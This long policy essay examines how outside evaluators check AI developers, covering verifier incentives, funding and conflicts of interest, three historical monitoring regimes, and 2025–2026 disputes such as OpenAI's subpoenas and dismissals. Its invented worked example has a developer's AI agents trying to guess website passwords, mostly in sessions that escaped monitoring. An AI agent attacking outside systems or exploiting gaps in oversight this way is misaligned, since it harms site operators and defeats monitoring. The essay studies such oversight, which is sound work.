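A developer that chooses its own verifier could get approval without finding a dishonest one. The FRONTIER Act treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose everyone agrees that a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and approves the precautions, while one who thinks it is 3% expects a loss of $30 billion and does not.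 Both may be competent and sincere, since nobody can measure such a probability well, and the developer will hire the first.

The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if verifiers believe it. Suppose a reputation for leniency would bring a verifier $20 million in extra fees, and its licence is worth $100 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 20%. If licences were revoked only after disasters, the chance would be lower than that, because most inadequate precautions never lead to a disaster. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be careful, though few firms might enter the market without some protection.

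The bill contains two useful correctives. A verifier keeps its licence if it found the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, so reporting a fault is safer than staying silent. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat, but the developer might be able to choose who carries it out. If the Under Secretary assigned the second verifier, leniency would be much riskier and most of the benefits of competition would remain.

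### Paying for the checkers

Evaluators that refuse developers' money mostly rely on donations. METR, for example, has reported commitments of about $71 million. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also influence which questions an evaluator asks, though a donor with no stake in a particular launch has less reason to want a favorable report than the company planning the launch.

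Some critics object to who the donors and evaluators are. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints that METR staff and others are too close to the companies and to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about catastrophes from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Axios that he joined after the investigation ended. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such staff.

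These ties could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Someone who has spent years worrying about AI catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while someone with friends at the company may go easy on it, and these biases may not cancel out. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people, because those with the necessary expertise have usually crossed paths with the companies, as the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield told NPR. It seems more practical to publish the ties, keep people off cases that involve their spouses or former teams, and have someone with a different background repeat the most important tests.

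Commercial firms also have conflicts of interest. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as one of its evaluation partners, has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. Officials who think METR is too close to the industry should probably worry at least as much about this arrangement.

Koivula and Tlaie, like the founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, propose a common fund. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies.

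The proposed fund would start with voluntary contributions, however, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founders. Developers that disliked the fund's assessors could jointly stop contributing. A law requiring the contributions would prevent that, and a public body could appoint the fund's managers for fixed terms. The fund would still need some back-checks and a right of access, since assessors can do little if a developer won't admit them, however well they are paid.

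### One claim from lead to sanction

Suppose a developer says its monitors check every session in which one of its agents can reach the internet. The developer and all the numbers here are invented.

A watchdog learns from the operator of a small website that automated visitors tried to guess its passwords 40 times in March. The visits came from an AI developer's network, but the developer has reported nothing unusual. The watchdog publishes the operator's logs and sends them to the state. Many victims never look at their logs, so the watchdog could easily have never heard about the attempts. The state could also fail to act if the official who receives the logs has no duty to read reports from the public and puts this one aside.

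An evaluator already working inside the company follows up on the lead. It runs 100 harmless sessions with hidden markers, 20 in each of the company's five computing clusters, then searches the monitoring log for them. It finds 80, and all 20 missing sessions ran in the fifth cluster. If the developer had not admitted an evaluator, or had limited it to particular models, nobody outside would have learned this. The evaluator might also need the company's consent to tell the watchdog or the state what it found.

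The test shows a gap, but not how many real sessions it affected, so the state demands billing records for March from the developer and from the cloud company that rents out the machines. The cloud company keeps its own records to get paid, so the developer cannot easily alter them. The demand could fail if the records no longer exist, or if the developer delays it in court until the model is obsolete.

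The billing records list 120,000 sessions and the monitoring log lists 102,000. The developer explains that 6,000 of the billed sessions are restarts that the bill counts twice, and the evaluator confirms this. That leaves 12,000 unmonitored sessions out of 114,000, or about 10.5%. Of the 40 visits to the website, 36 match unmonitored sessions, compared with about four expected by chance. The agents therefore misbehaved mostly in unmonitored sessions, which none of the three sets of records could have shown alone. This step works only if someone is allowed to see all three. If the evaluator's contract and the state's confidentiality rules each forbid sharing, each party will have only some of the records and none will be able to compare them.

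The state and the evaluator then publish the result with the developer's reply, but leave out the cluster's name and how an agent could reach it. A confidential settlement could have ended the matter before publication and left customers believing the original claim.

The sanction depends on what the developer knew. If its engineers honestly and reasonably believed that the monitors covered all five clusters, a rule against knowingly false statements, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would not apply. The state could still order the company to fix the gap and have the evaluator repeat the test until all 100 marked sessions appear in the log. If internal messages show that managers knew about the fifth cluster, a fine is appropriate, and it has to exceed what the company saved by leaving the cluster unmonitored.

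If each of these six steps had an 80% chance of succeeding, the process would end in a sanction only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The odds improve if one step can substitute for another. If either the watchdog's logs or the evaluator's test were enough to prompt the state's demand, the chance of getting past those two steps would rise from 64% to 96%, and the chance of a sanction to about 39%. If the evaluator had the right to publish even when the state drops the case, customers could still find out that the claim was false, though there would be no fine.

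## Joint monitoring in other fields: three histories of conflict

Most joint arrangements for checking AI are too new for anyone to know how they would fare in a conflict between the parties. Older arrangements in three other fields have already run into serious conflict. In these, civil society groups monitored nuclear testing in the Soviet Union, logging in Cambodia and factory safety in Bangladesh, each under an agreement with a state institution or an industry.

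### Seismic stations near a Soviet test site

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. Its officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small underground explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They also claimed that earlier Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

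Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed inviting a credible outsider to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to its moratorium on nuclear tests. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) describes how the American physicist Frank von Hippel found three candidates. The first, an international group of parliamentarians, could not do the monitoring unless the United States joined the moratorium too. The Reagan administration would not let the second, the US Geological Survey, take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that did no seismology, so it had to recruit university scientists.

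The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 to jointly run three seismic stations near each country's main test site. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first Soviet station opened on 9 July (Cochran, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1987). The NRDC estimated the project's first-year cost at $2.4 million (*Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986). Private foundations paid most of the American share (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987), and the Soviets built the facilities.

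Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo had strongly opposed letting the Americans in. When Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there. In the official record, however, the CPSU Central Committee supported the project in its resolution of 9 July 1986, *On building seismic stations*, and told the party's propaganda department to publicise it. Both accounts may be true, but either way the NRDC was in Kazakhstan because the Soviet leadership found its presence useful.

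The stations relied on the fact that explosions produce relatively more high-frequency vibration than earthquakes do. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a Norwegian recording in which a distant earthquake hid a small Soviet test. Filtering out the low frequencies made the test obvious. The new stations recorded high frequencies, and the teams drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite to shield the best instruments from surface noise.

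A cheat could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern. In theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 200, but in an American experiment in 1966 the factor was only about 60 at low frequencies, and less at high ones. If the signal grows in proportion to the size of the explosion, a 1-kiloton test would look like an unmuffled explosion of about 17 tons if its signal were weakened by a factor of 60, or 5 tons if by a factor of 200.

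In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons to see what the stations could detect. The stations recorded all three clearly, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). By chance, waves from an earthquake near New Zealand arrived about a minute before those from one of the explosions, and the researchers could easily tell the two apart. In a Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018), Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that three such stations could reliably detect explosions of about 10 tons. The stations would therefore catch the 17-ton case but perhaps not the 5-ton one.

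Measuring the size of a test was harder. The rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced waves more than twice as large as an American one of the same size. An analyst who used Nevada as the standard might mistake an 80-kiloton Soviet test for one of more than 160 kilotons. The stations in Kazakhstan helped measure this difference by recording American tests. Amramina and Pilipenko report that both countries' specialists eventually concluded that no test at Semipalatinsk had broken the limit. They work at the institute that ran the Soviet side of the project, but some American seismologists had reached the same conclusion before the project's results came in.

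The Soviets resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after a new American test. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reports that before the test they ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days. Cochran had asked Gorbachev the week before for permission to keep recording. The order did not break the agreement, because both sides had accepted in a memorandum that the research did not require recording nuclear tests. The Soviets argued that the project was meant to confirm the absence of tests, not to measure them.

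A military official flew to each station a few days before every test to seal the instruments, and an official came back the day after. The scientists then had trouble reaching the stations to restart them. By April, Cochran said, the stations had been off for about half the time since testing resumed. Stations that are off half the time cannot rule out secret tests, especially when the host knows when they are off. But seismometers in Norway and elsewhere kept recording, so the shutdowns could not hide the larger explosions. The NRDC also gained advance notice of the tests, which the Soviets had never announced before.

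The US government restricted the project too. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of a measuring technique the administration favoured. The Soviet government rejected these conditions, so its scientists got seven days in the United States and chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The Nevada network was not fully operating until early 1988.

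The project had no court or arbitrator to settle such disputes, so the scientists negotiated and appealed to officials they knew. A second agreement, in June 1987, gave the NRDC the right to record Soviet tests, which mattered most, and gave both sides all the data. But the NRDC gave up some closeness and day-to-day control, because the five stations would be more than 1,000 kilometres from the Soviet site and Soviet staff would run them from July 1988.

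Either government could end access on its own territory, but neither could take back recordings the scientists had already shared. In July 1986 the seismologists brought their first recordings to a meeting in Moscow and gave copies to congressional supporters of a test ban. The House of Representatives voted that August to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, although negotiators dropped the measure before it became law.

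The two governments ran their own joint measurements of nuclear tests in 1988. In June 1990 they signed a protocol that allowed inspectors at test sites and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. Congress forced a halt to American testing in 1992, and in 1996 countries agreed on a comprehensive test ban treaty, which has still not come into force. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives the project some of the credit, though all three took part in this diplomacy. In 1987, *Physics Today* wrote more cautiously that the project may have helped restart negotiations.

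Specialists learned less from the project than politicians did. Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that they had already known most of the results. But the Soviet Union had visibly let foreigners in, which made it harder to argue that verification was impossible. *The politics of verification*, a study of the official talks, concludes that opponents of limits on testing had misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and treated them as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. A good method of measurement therefore did not settle the dispute while one side preferred to keep it open.

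Velikhov and the NRDC also arranged for members of Congress to visit a disputed Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1987. The visitors concluded that the radar would violate a missile-defence treaty if it operated, but that the Pentagon was wrong to say it was suited to directing a missile-defence battle. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later. At the time, Soviet scientists were annoyed that some of the visitors had called the building shoddy. One compared them to guests who go home and tell everyone that the host's toilets are dirty. Evaluators inside AI companies may also find that their hosts resent the reporting of an embarrassing detail, even when the main finding is fair.

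### Independent forest monitoring in Cambodia

In 1995 Cambodia's government awarded 32 logging concessions covering more than 6 million hectares. The Asian Development Bank later called the scheme a "total system failure", according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Government muzzles forest watchdog*. In 1999 foreign donors, on whom the government depended heavily, insisted on an independent monitor. The International Monetary Fund's return to the country and a $30 million World Bank loan were conditional on it. The government appointed Global Witness, a British group that had been campaigning against illegal logging in Cambodia.

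Global Witness checked the work of the two ministries responsible for forests and also searched the forests for illegal loggers. When it was appointed, Global Witness said that it would have full access to government and company timber records, and that the government would have to act on any crime the group reported. Donors paid it directly because its terms required it to be independent of the ministries it reviewed. Global Witness partly filled the role of the third player that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, since it could see much of what the regulator saw, but it depended on the government to punish anyone.

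Global Witness's findings were unwelcome to influential people. In one report, it wrote that all but two of the concession companies had no experience of running a concession and had exploited their connections to those in power. It said the companies and their protectors had become rich, while forestry brought in only $92 million between 1994 and 2000. Floods in 2000, which the UN blamed on deforestation, had cost the country an estimated $156 million. Global Witness also reported widespread breaches of a logging ban. According to ODI, a British development think tank, relations with the government worsened as controversial cases came to light and little was done about them.

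On 22 January 2003 Cambodia's agriculture minister wrote to Global Witness that its role would end in three months, and it ended on 22 April. The government's spokesman said that the group had "broken promises" and that its three-year term was due to expire that day anyway, according to AFP's *Cambodian government says environment group "broke promises"* (2003). Global Witness replied in *Cambodian Government Terminates Independent Forest Monitoring* that the government was now in breach of the World Bank's conditions. Even if the government was right about the expiry date, an official body under review had been able to decide whether its reviewer stayed.

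The World Bank had some power over the government because it had been withholding $15 million for two years over the failure to reform forestry. Coren's *New witness of illegal logging poised to sign with government* (2003) reports that by November the Bank was pressing the ministry to sign a contract with SGS, a Swiss inspection firm. The selection of SGS was disputed. The Cambodia Daily's *Forest Monitor Faces Allegations of Corruption* reports one account that at least three nonprofits and several companies were invited to bid. But Eva Galabru, the former head of Global Witness in Cambodia, said she had been told that only one complete bid came in.

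The table compares the two monitors' terms.

| | Global Witness, 1999–2003 | SGS, its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Check the ministries' work and search forests for illegal logging | Judge whether official crime reports were complete, accurate and credible |
| Records | Full access to timber records | No guaranteed access |
| Reporting new crimes | Yes, and the government was supposed to act | Not in its terms |
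| Publication | Its own reports | Reports that government agencies had to verify |
| Who paid | Foreign donors | The Forest Administration |

The details about SGS's access and reporting come from Global Witness, which had lost the job to SGS. *See No Evil*, a critical article in the Phnom Penh Post, accepts that SGS's terms improved on an earlier version but calls them far more restrictive than Global Witness's. ODI, which had less at stake, also says that SGS interpreted the role more narrowly.

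The change in the main task probably mattered most. Suppose loggers are working illegally at 100 places and officials accurately report 20 of them. A monitor that checks only those reports will find no errors. SGS was also supposed to judge whether the reports were complete, and planned to send foresters, but finding the other 80 places would take the kind of search that had been Global Witness's main work. The new terms therefore made the completeness problem worse.

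The source of the monitor's funding also changed. After Global Witness criticised the choice of SGS, donors withheld the money they had offered for a monitor, according to a source in the Phnom Penh Post's *Conflict over forests getting worse, says USAID*. The government instead paid SGS for two years out of loan funds. Much like Gujarat's auditors under the old system, SGS was hired and paid by the body whose work it judged. This does not prove that SGS softened its findings, but it gave outsiders less reason to trust favourable ones.

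Its contract ended in December 2005. Two years later, the Phnom Penh Post's *Who's watching the forests?* described progress as stalled while the World Bank and the government argued about what to do next. Donors and nonprofits had become reluctant to take on the role.

Global Witness had kept its own evidence and went on publishing after its dismissal. In response, the government refused entry to one of the group's staff and ordered a ban on several others, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Ostracized NGO Refuses To Be Felled by Gov't*. In 2007 a forestry official called a new report "nothing more than an annoying sound" and said that nobody had investigated its allegations. The group could still inform the public, but it no longer had access to official records, and the government no longer had a duty to respond to it.

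The donors had made an independent monitor a condition of their money, but had left the terms very general and set up no neutral body to decide whether the government could dismiss the monitor. They could withhold a loan, but that is a clumsy way to settle a dispute over a monitor's conduct. The threat of that also gave the government a reason to appoint someone quickly, even someone with less power to investigate.

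### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The next month two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with clothing brands. About 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M, Primark and Adidas.

The Accord employed its own engineers to inspect buildings for structural, fire and electrical dangers. It published the inspection report and repair plan for each factory, so workers and journalists could see what was wrong and whether the owner had fixed it. The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Unions and brands had the same number of seats on the committee that ran the Accord, which had a neutral chair from the International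 Labour Organization.

Factory owners had not signed the agreement, but they had a strong reason to admit the engineers, because every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from any factory that refused to cooperate. The brands also promised to make repairs affordable for their suppliers, for example by offering loans or paying them higher prices.

Either side could take a dispute to the committee and then to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the result. The unions first used this process in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands. According to Freshfields' *Arbitrations commenced by workers unions under the 2013 Bangladesh Accord*, the unions alleged that the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs by the deadlines and had not negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable.

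On 4 September 2017 a tribunal of three arbitrators ruled that it could hear both cases. One brand settled in December. The other signed a settlement on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions had filed their latest arguments, according to the unions' law firm, Covington (2018). The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety* reports that the $2.3 million from the second case would help more than 150 factories. If they shared it equally, each would get at most about $15,000, which would probably cover only part of its repairs. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, and The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018) reports that the brands had by then met all the settlement terms.

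The arbitration therefore succeeded in getting two reluctant companies to pay, but it took more than a year, and the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the agreement. The unions also relied on lawyers who worked for free. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the cases, required the brands' names to stay confidential, according to IndustriALL. So although the public could read about a cracked column in a named factory, it could not find out which of the factory's customers had failed to help repair it.

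Arbitration could not protect the Accord from the Bangladeshi state, which was not bound by it. A factory that the Accord had barred from supplying its members went to court, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord's office to close by the end of November. Many factory owners and officials reasonably wanted local control over inspections, but the unions doubted that local institutions were ready. After an appeal and several postponements, the Accord reached an agreement with the garment manufacturers' association, and the Supreme Court accepted it in May 2019. The agreement let the office stay for about another year before handing over its work to a new Bangladeshi body.

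That body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's staff and inspections in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board. Giving the owners seats may have made the inspections more acceptable in Bangladesh and therefore more likely to last, but it also gave the inspected companies a say over their inspectors for the first time.

The brands still had a contract with the unions alongside the council's rules. A new International Accord, which took effect in September 2021, kept the brands' promises legally binding and relied on the council for inspections in Bangladesh. It later expanded to Pakistan. The unions had lost equal control over the inspectors, but they could still enforce the brands' promises outside Bangladesh. Global Witness had no comparable means of enforcement when Cambodia dismissed it.

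### How far the comparison with AI goes

A Soviet and an American seismologist could usually agree about what they saw in the same recording. Two engineers who calculate the load on a column should also get similar answers. Evaluators have no such agreed measure for many claims about AI models, including whether a model is inclined to deceive people.

Officials also argued for years about what seismic measurements showed about the size of Soviet tests, partly because they didn't know enough about the rock in Kazakhstan. Explosions of known size helped to supply that information. Auditing games, in which auditors look for a flaw planted in a model, serve a similar purpose for AI. But a planted flaw is a less reliable standard than a ton of explosive, because the explosive behaves in much the same way whoever sets it off.

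Physical evidence is also harder for the inspected party to control. Seismic waves cross borders, and a felled forest or an unsafe building can stay visible for years. Satellite images of data centres are probably the closest equivalent for AI, but they don't show what a model does. The records that show this are mostly on the developer's computers, and the developer can delete them or retire the model. An evaluator that loses access to an AI company may therefore lose much more than the NRDC did when it had to switch off its instruments.

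Binding arbitration could be useful for AI even when the parties disagree about whether a model is safe. The unions' cases against the brands were about missed deadlines and money for repairs, so the arbitrators did not have to decide how safe each factory was. Similarly, an arbitrator could decide whether a developer had handed over the logs it promised, or had removed more from a report than its contract allowed, without deciding whether its model was dangerous.

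## Disputes over AI verification in 2025 and 2026

The arbitrators in the Bangladesh cases had a contract to apply and the power to hear both sides. Nobody had quite that role in the 2025 and 2026 disputes over verifying AI developers, although courts dealt with parts of two of these disputes. OpenAI clashed with outside critics and then with three of its own safety researchers. A new US administration reshaped the government's testing body and, a year later, came into conflict with Anthropic.

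### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its move towards a for-profit structure. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. There were at least seven recipients by mid-October 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, which grades OpenAI in its safety index.

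OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly explained that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding. He later said that the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. This reasoning is fairer to Encode, which had chosen to enter the case, than to groups that had only criticised OpenAI.

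OpenAI used the subpoenas to seek much more than evidence of funding from Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the group, when and how much, and demanded all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

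OpenAI demanded all documents Encode had about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. The San Francisco Foundation, which also received a demand, said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also sent requests to a man in New York whose home belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. He said the company was named after a street where he used to live.

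Nathan Calvin of Encode alleges that the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. The documented breadth of the requests supports his complaint that OpenAI was asking about matters unrelated to Musk. But it does not prove intent to intimidate, since lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. Kwon said that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in lawsuits. He also pointed out, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin.

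Some people with less at stake also had doubts. In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI gather evidence about Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see how the nonprofits' funding was relevant, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

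Responding was expensive for groups this small. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $30,000 legal bill would have used up more than 40% of a year's income. When Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached refused, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

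The subpoenas also put the groups' sources at risk. The Midas Project had relied on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. Former employees may decide not to talk to a watchdog if they know a developer can demand its notes and messages in court.

Encode told OpenAI that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it, and by October 2025 Calvin had heard no more. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for, at least at first. Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict. Musk said he would appeal, according to UNB. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had been entitled to the nonprofits' documents, and no court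 appears to have ruled publicly on that question.

The subpoena recipients kept checking AI developers. The Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex about six months after receiving its subpoena, and the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its index in the summer. But the allegation relied largely on OpenAI's own report, so it is poor evidence about whether insiders were still willing to talk to the Midas Project.

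### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day. The table gives the researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them.

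| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Getting companies to commit to keeping models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
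| Wang | Campaigning for slower development of the most advanced AI | She had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting work, opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only verbally, without saying what he had told METR or when. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Associated Press (2026). They also denied having told the news site The Information about new model designs that make reasoning harder to monitor.

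OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety advocacy. In the statement printed by Financial Express, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was.

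The dismissals, Korbak's role and the two sides' statements are documented, but the motive is not. Both accounts could be partly true. For example, an engineer might tell a visiting evaluator that some transcripts are missing and describe the system that stores them. The evaluator needs to know about the missing transcripts, but the details of the system might be a trade secret. Whether the engineer broke a rule would then depend on the policy at the time. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies during the investigation, whereas OpenAI says the policies are clear. Dated copies of the policies would help settle this, but they are internal documents.

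METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment to NPR. It may have had a duty of confidentiality, and it was also hoping for further access to OpenAI, so its silence is little evidence of who was right. Its reasons to stay silent are still a weakness in the arrangement, because METR was probably the only outsider with direct knowledge of those conversations.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that the company reportedly fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the leak allegation was a pretext and that he had raised security concerns with the board. Repeated accusations make retaliation somewhat more plausible, but they can't establish what happened to Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

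The law would have given them limited help. SB 53 might protect Korbak's internal warnings if he gave them to the right people and the danger was specific enough, but not his conversations with METR. He would also have to connect the warnings to his dismissal.

The three researchers say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz noted soon afterwards on his blog, thezvi, that current employees had said nothing publicly about the case. They may have been afraid, agreed with the company, or known that it wanted no comment on a personnel matter. The effect that would matter most to an evaluator is employees withholding informal remarks, which outsiders cannot count.

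The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. But METR and Redwood published the summary of their pilot review on 22 October, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Another of the four, Transluce, plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

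The researchers had asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements partly do this, but their terms are restrictive. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Infobae reports that Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through the company. An employee in Korbak's position would now have a better idea of what is allowed, but an evaluator would be less likely to hear anything the company had not planned to disclose.

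The dismissals may not have caused these restrictions. The summer pilot had already limited the evaluators to some technical staff, and Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had wanted strict control over publication too. The White House Accord may have encouraged companies to keep their evaluators, because even a promise with no penalty can make dismissing them more awkward. OpenAI had signed the accord only days before news of the dismissals, and ITPro quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under it.

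### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The change of administration in January 2025 posed a different challenge for the US government's own evaluators. The US AI Safety Institute had depended on developers' goodwill from the start. In 2024 Sam Altman promised the institute early access to OpenAI's next foundation model, as The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* reports.

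In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become CAISI. The new centre kept the voluntary agreements and the security testing, and also took on opposing foreign regulation it considered burdensome for American companies. That role is in tension with examining those companies, because the same body might have to criticise a developer at home and defend it abroad.

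The agreements lasted through the change. The work OpenAI described in September 2025 had begun under the old name and recently expanded, and CAISI was still examining the company's models in early 2026.

The technical work therefore continued despite a change of governing party, a new name for the institute and a new emphasis on competition. But the main accounts of this work come from developers and concern security testing, which an administration keen on American AI could support as readily as its predecessor. It is less clear how many of the institute's staff stayed, or what happened to any research that the new leadership considered unimportant.

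CAISI's legal position also remained weak. In *A deal not worth making*, published in Transformer in October 2025, Shakeel Hashim listed "formal authorization" for CAISI among the things safety advocates should seek from Congress in return for limits on state laws. Without a law that sets out CAISI's duties, an administration can rename it, narrow its work or close it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

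According to Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. The same day, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to The News International's *AI safety battle*.

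In a court filing quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its technology, or change how its model behaves, during a military operation that crossed the company's "red lines". A military has good reason to worry about depending on software that its supplier can alter. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from another supplier, as it was already planning to do.

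The label went further, because it requires defence contractors to certify that they are not using Claude on Pentagon projects. Anthropic called this unlawful retaliation for keeping its safeguards. According to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, Anthropic's chief executive said officials had threatened the company with the label and suggested using a wartime production law to force it to remove the safeguards. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said the label arose from the policy preferences Anthropic had built into its model.

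The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that the military gave itself six months to replace Claude. That timeline makes the danger seem less urgent than the label implied, but it also shows how dependent the military had become on one supplier.

In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and that one judge dissented. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the government more often uses this label for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The ruling is not evidence that Claude failed any safety test.

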